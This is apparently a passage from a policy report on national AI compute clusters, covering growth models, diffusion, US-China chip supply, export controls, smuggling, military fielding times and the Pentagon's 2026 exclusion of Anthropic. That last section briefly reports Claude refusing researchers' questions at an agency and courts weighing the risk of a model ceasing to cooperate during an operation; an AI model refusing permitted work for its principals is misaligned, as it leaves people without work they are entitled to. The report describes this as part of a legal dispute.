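It could equally mean that the simulation leaves out what makes investors cautious. In the standard version, a single planner who knows the future chooses investment for everyone's benefit. Real companies don't know whether the next tenfold increase will automate a profession, and they keep only part of the gain if it does. Epoch AI offers an optional setting that adds uncertainty, which it expects to slow investment.

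Epoch AI also lists simplifications that tend to overstate the effect of compute. Data plays no separate role, and the same simple rule decides when any task becomes automatable, from filing a tax return to fixing a roof. Other omissions have the opposite effect, such as leaving out productivity growth from anything except AI. The results are most useful for showing what would happen if enough compute could automate nearly everything, which is the assumption most in doubt.

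### Weak links

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use many of the same ingredients and get much slower growth, because they treat tasks as links in a chain. If a hospital's paperwork costs nothing, the hospital still needs nurses. Economists measure how easily more of one task can make up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens when machines do some tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts:

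**new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here s is the share of GDP that the automated tasks account for today. Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at their preferred value of 0.3. Automating all work done at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by about 19 per cent if σ is 0.3, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. The gain depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only from past technologies.

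The 19 per cent is also low because the formula holds the work on all other tasks fixed, as if everyone whose job disappeared stopped working. If those people, and the equipment they used, moved to the remaining tasks and were just as productive there, that work would increase by half and total output would rise by almost 80 per cent. Retraining a programmer as an electrician takes time, so the short-run effect is probably closer to 19 per cent. Epoch AI's simulation covers the same two extremes, with displaced workers either all finding other work or all leaving the labour force.

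Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which leads to better machines and further automation. If machines improve at the pace of the past 70 years across American business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some tasks always need a person. The assumptions no longer make sense at that point, but the earlier years show how long growth takes to speed up even in this extreme case.

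Their work on the past supports the importance of coverage. If American firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, but machines had kept improving at those already automated, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. That share ranges from 57 per cent to more than 100 per cent, depending on σ. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". Halving the estimated pace of automation almost eliminates the minimum gap they find between the progress of machines and of workers. They describe the paper as preliminary.

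Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the large gains until machines can do almost everything. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert. A larger cluster therefore adds most to an economy if it removes the next bottleneck, and little if it makes an already cheap task cheaper. The participants in Merali's study who made good drafts worse were one such bottleneck.

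### What firms have gained so far

About 22 per cent of American firms used AI in the summer of 2026, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier, according to the Census Bureau's survey. The survey counts a firm as a user even if its only use is one employee drafting letters with a chatbot, so the share of work that AI does is probably much smaller than 22 per cent.

Large companies have gone further. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. About 37 per cent of firms reported any effect on earnings, roughly the same as a year earlier. If agents were already transforming whole businesses, that share would probably have risen. But a flat share could hide larger gains at the firms that already had them, and firms may pass savings on to customers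 through lower prices, which helps the economy without raising profits.

Research on software shows more precisely what limits the gains. In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a matching rise in downloads. Both figures can be true if coding had taken about 36 per cent of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, while everything else, such as deciding what to build, testing and reviewing, took as long as before. Under those assumptions, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 per cent.

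Downloads matter more for the economy than releases, because a program nobody uses adds almost nothing. The calculation treats a rise in activity as a rise in speed, which favors a higher estimate.

These findings fit growth limited by weak links better than explosive growth, but they cover a short period. Firms often have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive, and they are still learning which work to give to AI agents. Early results would look the same whether the gains were small or just delayed.

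### Ding's case for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that when a technology has uses across the whole economy, as electricity and computers do, the country that spreads it most widely benefits most. Such technologies raise productivity only after many ordinary industries adopt them, which usually takes decades. Ding thinks that, for these technologies, it is wrong to assume a country rises by dominating a new industry first and collecting the profits, as many accounts of national power do.

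He tests the argument on three industrial revolutions:

- **Britain, from the late eighteenth century.** France had excellent engineers at the top, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt iron machinery in ordinary workshops.
- **The United States, from the late nineteenth century.** Germany led in chemicals and other scientific industries. American firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
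- **Japan, in the late twentieth century.** Japanese firms took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. American firms adopted computers more widely, and Japan never did overtake.

Ding explains each case by what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools, professional bodies and links between universities and industry that teach ordinary engineers to use a technology. A national cluster is like Germany's chemical laboratories in that a country could own the best cluster and still gain less than a rival with more people who know how to use a good model in a hospital or a machine shop.

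As a rough estimate from Merali's figures, a country using the latest model for 22 per cent of exposed work would be matched by one using a model a year older for just under 25 per cent. With a model three years older, the second country would need to reach about 34 per cent. The comparison covers only work that the older model can do at all, so it favours diffusion.

Three cases can't prove a general rule, and other things also favoured the winners, such as the size of the American market. AI may also spread differently from electricity, because a firm can start using a new model on the day of its release, without buying machines, and can give it instructions in plain language. That might make broad engineering skills less important than they were for electricity. And if AI makes AI research much faster, the leader's model could become so much better that a year-old one would no longer be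 a substitute. But the evidence from firms so far favours Ding, because access to good models has spread much faster than the gains from them.

### Hosting a cluster or renting from abroad

If adoption matters most, a country may not need its own cluster, because its firms can rent AI over the internet for roughly the same price as firms in a country with a large one. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared the prices that Google and Amazon charged for an older generation of Nvidia chips in January 2026, and found that prices in most of the countries they studied were within a 10 per cent band. South Korea was the exception, at 23 per cent more. If a firm's AI costs a small fraction of the wages it saves, neither difference would change its decision to use AI.

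A host country keeps some benefits that a renter doesn't, and tax is the easiest to measure. Removing typical American state tax breaks would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt site $338 million over the site's life. India has offered foreign operators a 20-year tax holiday, which could be worth more than half a billion dollars to a site of that size. A government that gives such breaks gives up much of what it could gain from hosting. If officials could instead cut a year from the process, they could keep the $338 million and still leave the owner better off, because a year's delay costs an owner more than losing the typical American tax breaks would.

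Taxing clusters could matter more if AI moves income from wages to company profits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think countries that host none of this AI activity could see their tax revenue shrink. A data center alone gives only partial protection, because the host country can tax the landlord's profit, but the developer may book its profit from the model in another country.

Distance also slows responses slightly, though this makes little difference to most uses of AI today. The delay could matter more for industrial robots, self-driving cars and live translation, which have to react at once and may need models too large to run on the device. Privacy laws in many countries already require companies to process some data domestically. Ordinary regional data centers can meet both needs without a gigawatt site.

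The strongest economic reason to host a cluster is priority in a shortage, when a foreign provider might raise prices or serve its own country first. In an economy of $2.5 trillion, about the size of Italy's, a month without access would cost about $1.5 billion if AI had raised output by Acemoglu's 0.7 per cent. If AI had raised output by 13 per cent, as in the last row of the table, the month would cost about $27 billion, and probably more, because firms would no longer have the staff to do the work the old way. A gigawatt site costs $38 billion, so building one as insurance makes little sense if the gain is 0.7 per cent but could be reasonable if it is 13 per cent.

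The cluster works as insurance only if the government has a legal claim on its capacity, because foreign companies may already have sold all of it. Even with that claim, a model on local chips would gradually fall behind without updates from its developer. A smaller reserve might protect the most important users for much less money. At the same cost per gigawatt, 100 megawatts would cost about $3.8 billion, and the country could keep an open-weight model ready to run on it.

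## How long would a lead in compute last?

A country that gets ahead in AI keeps the advantage only until its rivals can do the same things. The United States leads China in chips and in the quality of its best models. Chinese developers have usually matched the best American models within months, but the American lead in chips has lasted for years.

### Who has the chips

Every estimate of national shares puts the United States far ahead, although the figures for China vary by a factor of three.

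| What analysts counted | United States | China | What the count misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 14–15% | Sites that outsiders haven't found |
| AI chips delivered since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | Computing that Chinese companies rent abroad |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025 | about 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | Smuggled chips and rented computing |

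The first row comes from Epoch AI's database of supercomputers, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues also use. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the database covers only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. The second row, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and estimates of domestic production, so it doesn't depend on locating individual data centers.

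The third row shows who owns the chips, wherever they are. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies together own less AI compute than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share has fallen over time. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points. Nobody has a good figure for rented computing, but the share China can use is probably somewhere near a tenth.

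### Plenty of power, few chips

China makes so few AI chips that its share is unlikely to rise quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to make only 1 to 2 per cent as many as the United States in 2026, after 1 to 4 per cent in 2025. Epoch AI compares the two countries' leading companies and expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips this year and Nvidia about 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so in H100 equivalents Huawei's output is just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's (880,000 against 23 million).

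Memory is the main shortage. An AI chip needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside its processor, and Chinese factories have only begun to make them in quantity. About 430,000 of Huawei's chips this year depend on South Korean memory stockpiled by the end of 2024 or on memory smuggled in during 2025. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

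Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by then, leaving the processors as the larger problem. American export controls keep the most advanced chip-printing machines out of China, so its leading manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors as TSMC into the same area. Huawei can use bigger chips and connect more of them, but Epoch AI thinks its chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

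China now generates far more electricity than the United States, although in 2000 it generated only a third as much. At the Horinger site, Huawei gets about 480 H100 equivalents from each megawatt. At that rate, its whole output for 2026 would need about 1.8 gigawatts, less than Microsoft's planned campus in Wisconsin. Cheap and plentiful power makes inefficient chips more practical to use, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

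The American lead in compute could end in the 2030s. In a LessWrong discussion of *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a paper on Huawei's large systems, one contributor gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030. By then, Chinese firms might have their own advanced chip-printing machines, and American companies might be short of power. Both possibilities are guesses, but they are the right things to watch. In the meantime, a war over Taiwan would probably hurt China more, since Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

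### How rivals catch up

**Better methods.** Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research finding that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold drop each year. That is close to the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's training run after about 27 months. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's median rate of 16-fold a year, it could do so after 10 months. If the rival's compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, the delays would shrink to about 14 months at the slower rate and 7 or 8 months at the faster one.

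**Published methods and shared knowledge.** A rival can move faster still if it knows what worked. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model just over four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two performed roughly equally well. Egan notes a widespread belief that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training on o1's outputs or through conversations between researchers. Knowing that reasoning models worked would also have helped. Methods for preparing data spread easily too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that has almost 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4 but matches it on several benchmarks because its developers carefully cleaned and selected their training data.

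Other countries can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. This helps both sides, because many of the best open-weight models, including Kimi and DeepSeek, are Chinese.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, works on closed models too, because a rival can pay for access and collect the answers. The developer can block suspicious accounts, but if it sells to millions of customers, a determined buyer will still get some answers. Distillation can shorten the developer's lead but can't put the rival ahead.

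**Theft of the parameters.** Stealing a model's parameters would end a lead in quality at once. Kimi K2.6's 500 gigabytes of parameters would take a little over an hour to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and a larger frontier model perhaps several hours. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not get the next version. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally withdrew the January 2025 framework, including its export control on model parameters, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A licence requirement wouldn't have stopped a thief anyway, so protection depends on the security of the companies' own networks.

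A government that built one enormous cluster and then stopped buying chips would have an ordinary one within a few years. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100 equivalents. At that rate, a country that owned a tenth of the total and bought nothing more would have 3 per cent after one year and 1 per cent after two, even if every chip kept working. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, brought in less than a tenth of the company's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

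### The measured lag in models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Both figures are close to the gap between o1 and R1. Egan expected in 2025 that export controls would widen the gap between American and Chinese models. There is no clear sign yet that it has widened, although the three figures measure different things.

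At a rate of 14 ECI points a year, a lag of four to seven months equals about 5 to 8 points. A developer would need roughly 2 to 3.5 times as much effective compute to gain that many points from training. The American lead in chips is at least twice that. Chinese developers must therefore be making up much of the difference, whether through efficient methods, copying or putting a larger share of their chips into a few models. The public evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

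The measured lags could understate the true gap. Analysts usually date a model from its release, so the gap is longer if the leading developer uses its best model internally for months before selling it. A follower can also tune its model to do well on well-known tests, which makes it look closer than it is. A lag of the same length would matter more if progress sped up. At three times the recent pace, a four-month lead would be worth 14 points, about as much as a year's lead today.

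### Why copies matter as well

A benchmark tests one copy of a model, so two countries with similar scores can get very different amounts of work from their models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents from legal imports and its own factories, plus about 660,000 smuggled ones. Colossus 2 alone now has almost 1.5 million. On the same assumptions as for Colossus 2, all of China's chips at that date could have run about 250,000 to 2.5 million instances of a large model if none were used for training. Based on each country's share of chips delivered since 2022, the United States could run about seven times as many.

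Comparing arithmetic speed alone may understate Huawei's chips, because AI agents depend heavily on memory. Huawei's best chip this year, the Ascend 950DT, moves data to and from memory half as fast as Nvidia's B300 and probably costs half as much, so the two offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei can't get enough memory to make many 950DTs. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory at 73 times Huawei's in 2026, falling to 11 times in 2028. Huawei designed a second version, the 950PR, with cheaper memory for the stage where a model reads its input, which depends less on memory.

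China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Having fewer chips to serve customers would help explain the gap, as would charging lower prices and releasing free open-weight models. Lennart Heim of RAND, whom Hanso quotes, argues that a "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time". If he is right, a rival could be four months behind on every test and still fall further behind in output each year. That advantage depends on firms finding useful work for the extra copies of AI models that more chips can run, and many firms have been slow to find it.

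### What export controls have slowed

The United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China from 2019 and of advanced AI chips from October 2022. The controls have slowed China's chip industry much more clearly than its development of AI models. They have kept SMIC's processes behind TSMC's and made memory scarce. Egan reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never a lack of money.

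The controls have also pushed Chinese buyers towards domestic suppliers, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang warned they would. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of new AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports stopped. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. Developers will probably keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. But Huawei has more reason to fix its software if its customers are guaranteed than if it has to compete with Nvidia.

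#### Smuggling

Smuggling has weakened export controls a good deal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute.

The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up the chips that prosecutors or journalists say have gone missing, almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Adjusting for false reports and undetected smuggling, assuming about a quarter of smuggling is detected, raises this to roughly 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers in banned chips by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000.

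The two methods agree, which is reassuring, but both rely on limited evidence. Two cases account for almost 90% of the reported chips. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns a Singaporean cloud company whose data centers appear to hold far fewer chips than it imported. Most of these claims have not been tested in court. Trade statistics offer separate support, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

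#### Renting abroad

A Chinese company could also rent banned chips in another country, which American rules generally allowed until recently. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for much of this renting. A supplier now needs one if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will give a company that is based in China, or has a Chinese parent, more than a set amount of computing. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is roughly 760 H100 equivalents, well below the 2,048 chips DeepSeek reported using for the model underlying R1.

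Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Enforcement will be hard because a customer can hide behind intermediaries. Nvidia had earlier told data center operators to get at least 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*, but it is unclear how well that worked. The new rule's effect on Chinese developers will depend on how much computing power they were renting, which outsiders don't know.

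#### H200 sales

Washington loosened its limits on direct sales during 2026, but Beijing then tightened its own. In January, BIS began considering licences for the H200 case by case. Sales to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and each chip had to be independently tested in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Washington approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

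Beijing held up most of the imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 waited in Hong Kong, according to Reuters reports in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. On 17 November, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

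Each H200 counts as one H100 equivalent, so the 600,000 waiting chips equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived. China's present shortage is therefore partly its own government's choice, and export controls don't explain the whole American lead. Beijing could also change its mind and admit the chips within weeks.

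### What a few months are worth to a military

Armed forces benefit from a better model only once something that depends on it is in service. The time this takes is the fielding time, and it can cancel a lead:

**lead in use = lead in models + rival's fielding time − own fielding time**

The table assumes a six-month lead in models, near the upper end of the measured lags. Of the leader's two delays, 14 months is how long it took American intelligence agencies to get GPT-4, and one month is the Pentagon's current target. The other times are illustrative.

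| Case | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Lead in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New missile, both programmes on schedule | 60 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| New missile, leader's programme 10% late | 66 months | 60 months | none |
| Planning software, leader as slow as with GPT-4 | 14 months | 6 months | rival ahead by 2 months |
| Planning software, leader meets its 30-day target | 1 month | 6 months | 11 months |
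| Cyber tools, both sides fast | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months |

A six-month lead matters little for a missile. The weapon may stay in service for 25 years, so the leader would have it alone for about 2 per cent of that time, and one ordinary delay in testing would use up the lead. The rival's engineers can also switch to newer models during the five years and finish with better tools than the leader started with. The number of agents probably matters more, since a design office that can run seven times as many for five years has a much larger advantage than one with a slightly better model for the first six months. Even then, test flights and factories would limit what the extra agents could do.

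Software can make a short lead valuable, but the rows for planning software show that faster approval can matter more than a better model. The leader would gain more than twice as much time by cutting 13 months from its approval process as it does from its six-month lead in models. A rival that approves software quickly could also give its staff a better model than the leader's staff have, even if its developers are behind the leader's.

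A lead of a few months comes closest to being potentially decisive in cyber operations. If the lag of four to seven months holds, a Chinese model would have matched Claude Mythos Preview's April 2026 result on the simulated network sometime between August and November. Until then, the United States had a head start in repairing its own software and breaking into foreign networks. An intruder who stays hidden can keep access to a network long after the other side's models have caught up.

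A lead of this kind also requires keeping the model away from the rival. If the developer sells it to the public, foreign hackers may get access through an intermediary on the day of release, with only the developer's safeguards to stop them. Keeping it private protects the lead but costs the developer revenue and leaves domestic companies without the best tool for finding flaws in their software. Once the rival has an equally good model, the leader can still run about seven copies for every one the rival runs, which helps most with work that can be split up, such as searching millions of lines of code.

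## Why do governments treat these clusters as strategic assets?

A country gains little from a head start in AI if a rival can steal the model or disable the site that runs it. That is one reason officials now talk about data centers as they once talked about oilfields, though they rarely explain what makes something "strategic". *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) defines an asset as strategic if it needs attention from the highest levels of the state because companies and individual military services won't by themselves do what the country needs to compete with other countries.

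### Three factors

Ding and Dafoe turn the definition into a formula:

**strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization**

Importance is what the asset adds to the economy or the armed forces. An externality is a benefit or harm to people other than those making the decisions, so firms invest too little or take too much risk. Nationalization here means how far the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership.

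The three factors multiply, so an asset that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them. ITER, the 35-nation fusion project, would be extremely hard to copy, but its results will spread to many countries. Aircraft engines score highly on all three, and Chinese producers still trail the leaders despite government support.

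The economic importance of clusters depends on which estimate is right. The 0.7 per cent gain Acemoglu estimates would be worth about $235 billion a year to the United States, and a 13 per cent gain would be worth about $4.4 trillion. In military work, having the best model matters a great deal for breaking into networks but hardly at all for recognising tanks from a drone.

The externality is harder to find, at least in the United States. Ding and Dafoe describe three ways it can arise. Some assets have such high barriers to entry that firms hold back from investing. A gigawatt site costs $38 billion, but American companies are still spending $670 billion on clusters this year. Other assets, such as railways in the nineteenth century, benefit many firms that never paid for them. AI probably does too, but firms benefit by using models, which they can do from almost anywhere.

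The third kind of externality is dependence on a few suppliers. In the First World War, German factories needed nitrates for explosives, but the British blockade cut Germany off from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. A firm that buys from the cheapest supplier doesn't consider the harm a blockade would do to the rest of the country. This problem applies strongly to AI chips, which come from very few producers, and to countries that rent all their AI from abroad. Companies also have too little reason to protect their AI models from theft by foreign states, because they consider their own losses but not the harm to the country.

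Only some of a cluster's benefits stay in the country that hosts it. Firms in most countries pay similar prices for computing power, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so much of the benefit crosses borders. The host country keeps the tax revenue, legal authority over the site and first claim on its chips in a crisis. This suggests that Washington has a better reason to protect clusters and secure its chip supply than to pay for more of them. For a country with no cluster, the main concern is dependence on foreign ones.

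The same paper warns that better hardware may not be enough. Germany had better radar than Britain early on, but its navy kept the work from its air force. Two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected a British bombing raid, but nobody sent up fighters. Britain, by contrast, had connected its radar to a working air defence system. The American targeting records for Minab failed in a similar way, because one system held the correction and another chose the target.

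### Oil, uranium and computing power

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of AI data centers with the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. They think a country or bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing power could do real harm by credibly threatening to take it offline. That is plausible for the first few weeks, because demand for AI already exceeds supply and customers who lost 5 per cent of the world's capacity overnight would have few spare chips to move to.

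The comparison with oil weakens after that. The world's AI compute has been growing 3.3-fold a year, or about 10 per cent a month, so it would recover from a 5 per cent loss in roughly two weeks, though it would still be smaller than it would otherwise have been. Oil production grows far more slowly. A producer that shuts its wells can sell the oil later, while an idle data center loses its computing time for good. At Carnegie's price, a gigawatt site would forgo almost $2 billion a month, and if the owner replaces the chips every four years, each idle month uses up about 2 per cent of their working life. Foreign companies may own those chips, in which case the host would be seizing their business to make its threat. The chip industry resembles OPEC more closely, because a few companies, including ASML, TSMC and Nvidia, can hold back something that others can't replace for years.

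The other common comparison is with nuclear material. Enriching uranium and training frontier models both require large plants that use a lot of power and equipment from a few suppliers, and satellites can find the biggest sites. But the amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes, and international inspectors use a figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The compute needed to repeat a given training run falls about threefold a year on the lowest estimates, so a limit that covers today's frontier model would not cover an equally good one trained two years later with a ninth of the compute. A model can also be stolen by copying it, which leaves the original in place. Uranium has few civilian uses outside power stations, whereas clusters are used mostly for ordinary work for companies.

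Uranium is also a cautionary example. Governments thought the ore was scarce in the 1940s, but prospectors then found plenty of it in many countries. Ding and Dafoe conclude that uranium became more important in the nuclear age, but that no buyer could shut the others out for long. Advanced chips could also become hard to withhold if China learns to make them in quantity.

### Who controls a cluster?

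Four parties have some control over a cluster, and each can block the others in a different way.

| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Tax, inspect and regulate the site, require local partners, cut off its power | The chips, the model and its updates usually come from abroad |
| Owner of the chips | Choose the customers and the price | Contracts, the host's laws, export licences |
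| Chip supplier and its government | Refuse to sell more chips or attach conditions | Has little hold over chips already delivered |
| Model developer | Set terms of use, train the model to refuse requests, stop sending updates | Needs access to chips, and customers can switch to another model |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues concede that a data center Microsoft builds in Kenya is still largely foreign infrastructure. But they think the host gains some bargaining power, because a company that has invested billions in local buildings is easier to bargain with than one that sells from another continent. But the supplier's power grows over time, since a site that gets no new chips soon falls behind.

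The agreements that President Trump announced with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025 show how governments try to divide this control. The Emirates plan a campus in Abu Dhabi of up to 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary deal would let the country import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the local company G42 and the rest to American companies building there. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, each year's imports would need about a gigawatt of power. Washington would keep some control through the chip licences, and American firms would own most of the hardware, but the land, the electricity supply and the police would be Emirati.

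Brookings describes the risks to the United States of placing AI clusters abroad. Local law may let the host country compel a company to hand over data or change how a site operates. If enough American AI depends on one region, the host gains leverage in any diplomatic dispute, and Washington may take on a duty to defend the sites, as it has with Taiwan's chip factories. Spies could also steal model parameters or the chips themselves. An Nvidia H100 is fairly easy to carry off, but Cerebras's WSE-3 is much larger and harder to steal.

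Brookings asks which work should be done abroad, and doesn't oppose building there. Inference for ordinary users benefits from being near them, whereas a training run can be almost anywhere, so there is less reason to put it in a risky place. The Brookings project is at an early stage and has funding from Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that builds such sites, but the distinction is useful regardless. A government could welcome foreign sites for inference and insist that frontier training stay at home.

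### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most public fight over control in 2026 was between a government and a developer in the same country. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Talks on how the military could use Claude then broke down because the company insisted on its limits for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon wouldn't accept any limits beyond those in law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 3 March 2026, three days after the air campaign against Iran began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred its products from the department's contracts.

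He based the order on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two federal courts. On 27 August a court in California rejected the order under one law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a security system. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the order under the other law by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the ruling a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon.

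The courts disagreed partly because the laws differ. The second law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, so the government didn't have to show that Anthropic meant harm. The dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's and the government's motives. The appeals court held that Hegseth acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public campaigning on AI safety.

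The majority cited a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The judges found the Pentagon's fear that people could die if a model stopped cooperating during an operation reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

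The same reasoning could apply to any developer, since each trains its own models. It applies even more to a country that runs a foreign model on its own chips, because that country's courts may have no authority over the developer. An open-weight model avoids part of the problem, since the user can retrain it and nobody can withdraw it.

The contract was small, worth about as much as a 100-megawatt site earns in a month. The Pentagon's main leverage was its power to order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for the department. Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling. The exclusion also hurts the Pentagon, which loses access to the models of one of the few companies at the frontier. Neither side's position depended on owning a cluster. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, some of it at the same Tennessee site as the company behind Grok, the model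 the Pentagon turned to.

### The strikes of 1 March

A foreign government can also disrupt a data center by attacking it physically. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East. According to Brookings, Amazon confirmed that the attacks damaged the buildings and cut power to parts of the infrastructure. The attacks also set off the fire-suppression systems, and the water did further damage.

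Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain facility because it supported American military and intelligence operations. This justification comes from a combatant and doesn't establish what ran on those machines, but it shows the risk of mixing military and civilian work. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action. A bank or hospital using the same cloud can then lose service because of another customer's military work. Separate military data centers reduce this danger, which is one argument for the Pentagon's AI Arsenal request, though its funding is uncertain.

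The strikes also changed the commercial case for building in the Emirates. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the Emirates and the United States are the most attractive places to build, largely because Emirati projects move quickly. If war delayed those projects by a year and a half, the Emirates would fall to fourth.

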